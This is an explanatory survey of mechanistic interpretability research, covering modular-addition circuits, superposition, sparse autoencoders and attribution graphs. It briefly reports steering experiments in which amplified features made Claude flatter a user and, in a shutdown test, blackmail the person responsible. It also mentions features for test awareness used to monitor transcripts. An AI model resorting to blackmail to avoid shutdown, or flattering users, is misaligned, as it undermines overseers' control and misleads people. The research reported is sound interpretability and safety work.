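Using both values of k instead of one increases the right answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5, because both waves peak at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. Modulo 113, a single wave would barely distinguish the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998. But which wrong answers come that close depends on k, so a few waves together can separate the right answer from all the wrong ones. The network uses five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

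### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found this structure with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. They give four lines of evidence:

- **Periodic activations.** Of 56 possible frequencies, only six have a noticeable size in the token vectors, and later parts of the network use five of them. The attention patterns, neurons and logits also rise and fall in regular waves as a and b change.
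- **Output weights.** The map from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the neuron activations closely match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained.
- **Single neurons.** For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of products of sines and cosines at one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.
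- **Ablation in Fourier space.** The researchers wrote the logits for all input pairs as a sum of waves and set some of the waves to zero. Removing any of the five key frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

The ablations are the strongest evidence, because they show that the network depends on these waves and on little else. The researchers could also check every possible input, so their results don't depend on the choice of prompts, as the IOI circuit's scores did. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. But a formula that matches a neuron's output doesn't explain how the neuron's weights produce it.

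### Gradual change before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they defined two progress measures to look for traces of it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead of memorization.

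For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised, and excluded loss fell along with the training loss. From then until epoch 9,400, the network was building the algorithm, so excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the training and test losses hardly moved. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers.

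These measures explain the jump only in hindsight, because they require the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when a jump will come.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports even earlier traces in simple feed-forward networks. The researchers read the phase of each neuron's wave (how far the wave is shifted) from the weights, then built idealised networks from clean waves with the same phases. Some of the original networks had trained on so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40%, yet the idealised versions reached 95.8%. The phases must therefore contain much of the solution. But the researchers supplied the clean waves, so the result doesn't show that the original networks could already add.

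*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why each neuron in a simplified two-layer network settles on one frequency. It proves that the frequency that starts out large and with well-aligned phases comes to dominate the others in that neuron. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone does not always end up with a single frequency.

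### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the network can lead to a different algorithm. They called the algorithm described above the "clock" because it adds angles as a clock adds hours. This algorithm has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can help with. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 with constant attention, which could only add the two inputs' vectors together.

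These networks use the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all give 4, and the three midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. In general, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the line depends only on the sum, so the network has to find out which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices, hence the name "pizza". The angle in the formula is half the one the network needs, but neurons can double it using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The logit of c from one circle is then approximately

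|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, which is absent from the clock's formula, causes a weakness. If two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. On a clock face, this happens for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. The networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. One network was 32.8% accurate with only one circle kept and 91.4% accurate with three. For each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

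Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the normal attention they kept and found a sharp transition from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. However, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, most of which they left unexplained.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the two algorithms belong to one family. They compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle and include the right answer. Groups from different frequencies overlap at that answer. They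 prove that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to score clearly above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and plain feed-forward networks.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), arguing that the clock does not occur naturally in these networks. They trained hundreds of networks and also examined Zhong and colleagues' clock network, where the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc of midpoints as in the pizza network.

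The outputs of Zhong and colleagues' two example networks still differ. In the pizza network, the right answer's logit varied only 17% as much among pairs with the same difference a − b as it did across all pairs, compared with 85% in the clock network. But both networks combine several circles that each give an imperfect answer, so they share an algorithm at that level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an explanation without first writing the explanation down.

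### From explanation to proof

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that earlier studies had not explained how the feed-forward block does its part. Those studies described what goes in and what comes out, and confirmed the description by trying all the inputs. Yip and colleagues found that in pizza networks the neurons together approximate an integral:

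∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over all phases φ from −π to π. Each neuron has its own phase and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. This explains why the phases in the weights are spread almost evenly around the circle and why each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. Yip and colleagues also used this interpretation to calculate a bound on the block's error from its weights, without running it on every pair.

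They took this standard from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, but such a proof is long and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee.

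Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has a single attention head, which attends far more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The table gives the average accuracy that different proofs guarantee.

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
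| Split the network into three paths and check fewer inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring that some parts hardly vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is far shorter because, in this kind of network, correct answers on certain sequences with at most three different numbers guarantee correct answers on the rest. A better explanation can also strengthen the guarantee. In the last two rows, using one extra fact about the network doubles it, with a proof of about the same length. Among proofs that assume the head's attention depends only on the size of each number, the guarantees were stronger for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

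The main obstacle to a proof is the small errors that the explanation doesn't cover. They mostly cancel out in the real network, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the head's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

This problem gets worse in larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful guarantees for single feed-forward layers but not for the whole model.

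### How far complete explanation extends

One way to make progress is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers forced nearly all of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In a model trained on Python code, they traced how the model closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons detect the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text. At equal performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers. But sparse models need far more computing power to train, and the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

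Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary trained network into a sum of simple components, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) removes random amounts of the components that an input supposedly doesn't need and checks whether the output stays the same. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but these networks were only slightly larger than the ones an earlier method could handle.

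A small network is not necessarily easy to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they could not fully explain a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. The modular addition network has more than 200,000 parameters, but nearly all of its computation follows one regular pattern.

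## Sparse autoencoders and the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers could explain the modular addition network because it does only one task. Large language models do many, and it is hard to work out how by studying single neurons, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If so, the features don't line up with single neurons, and researchers need another way to find them.

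### Three features in two dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to find out when a network makes use of this room. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, and then tries to restore the original:

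x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training penalises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero most of the time.

For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The directions are then (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the interference between any two, measured by their dot product, is −0.5. The table shows the values the network reconstructs if b is zero and every active feature has the value 1.

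| Active features | h | Dot products with A, B and C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model reconstructs a single active feature perfectly because the ReLU removes the negative interference. It reconstructs two active features at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

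Whether the triangle is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active. If each is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give A and B a dimension each and always output the average value of C, for an error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller (0.00015 against 0.0099). At p = 0.5 it is more than twice as large (0.56 against 0.25), and the two are equal at p = 1/3. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains why rare features can share dimensions with little harm relative to the benefit. The benefit of storing a feature is proportional to how often it occurs, while the harm from two features being active at once is proportional to the square of that frequency.

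A trained network with two dimensions and five features of varying importance stored only the two most important features when all five were constantly active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Researchers also dispute whether the neurons that first suggested superposition are good evidence for it.

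### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large set, it may be possible to recover the set from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It is a small auxiliary network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x from the language model and computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, plus a constant vector c:

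x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The full set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has many times more entries than x has dimensions. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes every active feature, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from dense, meaningless mixtures, since it has so many directions to choose from. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty and leave x̂ unchanged.

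The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of the features it does find. If a single feature of unit length has true strength a, the value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. Two popular variants avoid this. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the K largest activations for each input. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

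Researchers hope that sparse descriptions will also be understandable, but they have to check this separately because the loss does not measure meaning.

### Up to 34 million features

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find understandable features in a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model in everyday use. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

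To see what a feature represents, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most strongly. One feature in the largest dictionary responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to neuroscience, transport infrastructure or particular people and countries. The researchers then took about 1,000 activations of each of four clear features and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the text matched the proposed label. Texts that produced strong activations consistently matched the label, while weak activations were less specific. For example, the bridge feature responded weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

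These ratings test whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

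The four features were hand-picked, so the researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. The features were also not simply copies of neurons, since 82% of those tested in the smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

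Some features were more abstract. One was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and other programming mistakes, so it appears to represent errors in code rather than typing errors in general.

### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations in order to change its behaviour. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can hold feature i at a chosen value v while the model writes:

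x′ = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic released a version of the chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers. Turning up the code-error feature made the model produce an error message for correct code. Turning it far down made the model predict what faulty code would have output without the fault.

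Several experiments concerned safety. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", setting a feature for flattering praise to five times its maximum activation made Claude call the user an unmatched genius. When a user asked the model to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. Setting a feature for inner conflict to twice its maximum activation made the model name the word and explain that it could not forget it.

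These results are good evidence that the labels describe something about each direction's effect, because the researchers had chosen the labels without looking at any effects. But most of the values were far higher than any the model reaches by itself, so the experiments show what a direction can cause but not how much it contributes in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues also write that their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

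Ablation gives more direct evidence of how the model ordinarily uses its features. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". The two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" represented sadness and a need to be alone. Two of the most active features, which responded to the word "alone" and to "be" in phrases like "want to be", had little effect on the answer.

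### What the dictionaries leave out

The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working features.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Finding every feature in every layer this way would probably take much more computing power than training the model did. However, several features can together represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, "large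 non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

Dictionaries of different sizes also divide the same concept differently. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. This pattern, called feature splitting, makes it hard to say how many features the model has or which level of detail it uses.

A related problem, feature absorption, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for animals and another for whatever distinguishes elephants from other animals, and their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An elephant activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the elephant feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector by itself for a penalty of 1.41λ. The animal feature then does not activate on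 elephants. The examples that activate it most would still all be animals, so its label would look right, but anyone who used it to detect animals would miss every elephant.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features when only their random starting weights differed. If a dictionary consisted of the model's own units, training it again should produce the same units. Researchers can therefore use a feature to describe the activations, but they need further evidence before treating it as a basic part of the model.

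### Dictionaries with random parts

Randomising a network showed that some heat maps for image classifiers hardly depended on what the network had learned. Similarly, Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. This may be because text has a lot of structure, some of which survives in the activations of an untrained network. If so, an interpretable feature may reflect the structure of the text more than what the model has learned.

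Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector of 100 numbers was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from a set of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a related design recovered only three of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text, but the researchers expect correlations to make the task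 harder.

They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions that had random parts. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The editing score in the table measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

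| Autoencoder | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that selects the most active features across a batch of inputs. The researchers also had a language model predict from each feature's description which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that used only the single best feature to detect a concept was 70% accurate with both the fully trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by luck.

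Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The results support this most clearly for single-feature detection, where completely random directions did as well as trained ones. On the other tests, the close matches come mainly from the soft-frozen version, whose directions start out random but still have a lot of room to learn. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The researchers describe the results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

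### Simple methods that did better

An imperfect dictionary could still be the best tool for a practical task, so researchers tested sparse autoencoders against simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) summarise the two largest comparisons in *Position*.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of classifier on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. One kind used the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and the other used the features that an autoencoder extracted from them. The features gave no advantage, even when there were few examples or some labels were wrong.

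AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), tests detection and steering on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods beat the autoencoder at detection, including a linear probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. In the steering test, the model had to answer a question fluently while including an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about where to go today. Asking for the concept in the prompt and further training the model on suitable answers both worked better than increasing a feature's activation.

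In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results with sparse autoencoders and said it would make research on them a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues offer explanations for both failures. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations and reconstructs the activations only partly, so the features cannot contain more information about a concept than the activations do. On steering, they argue that companies train their models to follow instructions, and an instruction to include a topic in an answer is easy to follow.

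Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in a few cases, with features working better than a simpler method. They built directions by subtracting the activations for one or a few examples without a concept from those for examples with it. They could not interpret these directions, most of which failed to steer the model where features succeeded. But the directions came from very few examples, and the later comparisons tested the simpler methods more fairly.

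Later work by Arad and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right features. AxBench used the feature that best predicted whether a concept was present, which may not be the feature that best makes the model express that concept.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

In all these comparisons, the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't know this in advance. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, while a dictionary supplies millions of candidate concepts that researchers can search.

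For example, Movva and colleagues studied which properties of a news headline attract readers. They trained an autoencoder on vectors that represented the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Another study used features to identify what people reward when they rate chatbot answers. It found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to mark down answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Researchers have also used features to compare two versions of a model, and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

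This defence partly answers the objections about reliability. Once a feature has suggested a hypothesis, researchers can test it without the feature by labelling the headlines directly for the relevant concept. A flawed feature then wastes some time but does not affect the conclusion. The defence is weaker when researchers want to know what the model itself represents, because labelling the text cannot settle that. They then need to intervene on the model.

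Researchers first probed Othello-GPT on the assumption that it represents discs as black and white, and missed that it represents them as "mine" and "yours". Templeton and colleagues point out that dictionary learning would not have required this assumption. However, Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning, found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT.

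### Choosing among thousands of active features

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to study its models. The June issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect transcripts in which a model behaves in a worrying way and look for important features that are active in them, such as features for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then watch for these features in other transcripts. The main difficulty is the amount of data, since even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice.

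One remedy, which the researchers tried on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, is to average the residual stream over a whole message and train the autoencoder on these averages. In one example, an assistant had to find the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and wrongly answered 95. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the averaged version was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the averaged features as the more complete description of a message 77% of the time. However, they were worse for picking out the right message from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because ordinary features often reflect specific words.

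Another difficulty is that features with almost identical labels can have different effects. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes two features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both respond to the word "green" and raise the logits of green-related tokens. When a model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature feeds into later features about the numerical codes computers use for colours. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

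The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to have this effect, and scored the position of the correct feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5. When Claude Opus 4.7 had only the texts that activated each feature most, which are the usual basis for labels, the score was 0.457. Adding the output tokens each feature makes more likely improved the score to 0.446, and also adding the later features each one connects to improved it to 0.355.

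The sample is small, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Still, with a score of 0.457, the usual labels predicted effects among lookalike features hardly better than chance. The same approach helped in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognised the test and refused. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it, and only that feature made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers amplified it.

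## Tracing the steps from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A feature's label describes what a model represents at one point, but not how later layers use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looks for the steps by tracing the answer back through the model, feature by feature, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025). Both papers come from Anthropic.

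### A stand-in for the feed-forward blocks

Sparse autoencoders supply features, but feed-forward blocks lie between the features of one layer and those of the next. These blocks are nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) addressed this with transcoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features from a large dictionary, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. Its features replace the block's neurons, which lets researchers follow connections from feature to feature.

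Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

and the predicted output of that layer's feed-forward block is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

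Training reduces the gap between the predicted and true outputs, and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanations because their features can write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer show a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer.

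Putting the transcoder in place of all the feed-forward blocks produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer model, on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. That is too low to treat one as a substitute for the other, so the researchers correct the replacement model separately for every prompt they study. The corrected version, which *Circuit Tracing* calls the local replacement model, has three ingredients:

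- The transcoder replaces the feed-forward blocks, as before.
- The attention patterns, meaning the shares of attention that each head gives to each token, keep their values from the original model's run on the same prompt. So do the rescaling factors.
- At every token and layer, an error term adds the difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoder's prediction.

The output now matches the original model's exactly, but only because the error terms correct any difference, so the match is no evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

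### Edge weights and pruning

An attribution graph shows which parts of the local replacement model influenced which others on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold, so direct effects between features are linear. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

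A(s→t) = a_s × Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t

The sum runs over the layers ℓ from the source's layer to the last one before the target's. a_s is the source's activation, d_s(ℓ) is the vector the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector the target uses to read the residual stream. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from layer ℓ to the target. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied.

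In an invented example with a stream of two numbers, a source in layer 5 has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0.5, 1) at layer 6. A target in layer 7 reads with (2, 1). If both are at the same token and no head is involved, J leaves the written vectors unchanged. Each dot product is then 2, and the edge weight is 2 × (2 + 2) = 8. If the source is instead at an earlier token, and the only route is a head in layer 7 that gives this token 60% of its attention and copies the vector unchanged, the weight is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The formula treats the 60% as fixed, so the weight doesn't show why the head attends to that token.

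Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the matrix of these shares, the total influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers manually group features with similar roles.

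### The Texas step

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate a group of features about Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model name a capital. Both groups raise the logit of "Austin", directly and through features that promote that word. Alongside this two-step route, the graph contains a direct path from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features.

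Lindsey and colleagues then tested these groups in the original model, which normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. They suppressed a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Suppressing the Dallas features made two other state capitals, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the leading answers. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals.

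If the model reaches Austin by first representing Texas, replacing the Texas features with those for another place should make it output that place's capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested this by taking the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland and activating them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. It repeated the test with four other places. The table shows the results, with the strength of the new features given relative to their activation on their original prompt.

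| Replacement for Texas | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is stronger evidence than a successful ROME edit, because nobody optimised the inserted features to produce a particular answer. However, the California features came from a prompt whose answer was already "Sacramento", so some of them might represent the city as well as the state. The suppression experiments make this less likely to be the whole explanation, since the model needs a separate group of features to name a capital. The features were also inserted at unnatural strengths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places outside the United States must be inserted more strongly because they fit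 less well into this circuit.

Some of the measured effects are weak evidence that the graph is correct. Lindsey and colleagues hold the layers up to a chosen point at their altered values, so the direct effects within those layers automatically match the graph. They also usually pick the layer range that gives the largest effect. For these reasons, they treat changes in the model's answers as the most important check.

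### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows two main parallel routes. One approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

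Ameisen and colleagues call the features that respond to such pairs of numbers lookup-table features, and they show why the transcoder needs them. Before thresholding, a feature that reads two numbers directly has the value g(a) + h(b), where g(a) depends only on the first number and h(b) only on the second. Suppose this value is above zero, making the feature active, for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3) is positive. The same four terms make up the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must also be active for at least one of those, although neither sum is 5. A general detector for sums of 5 therefore needs an intermediate step.

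The two routes are largely separable. Suppressing the features for the last digit of either number disrupted the last-digit route but left the rough estimate mostly intact. With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But with the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

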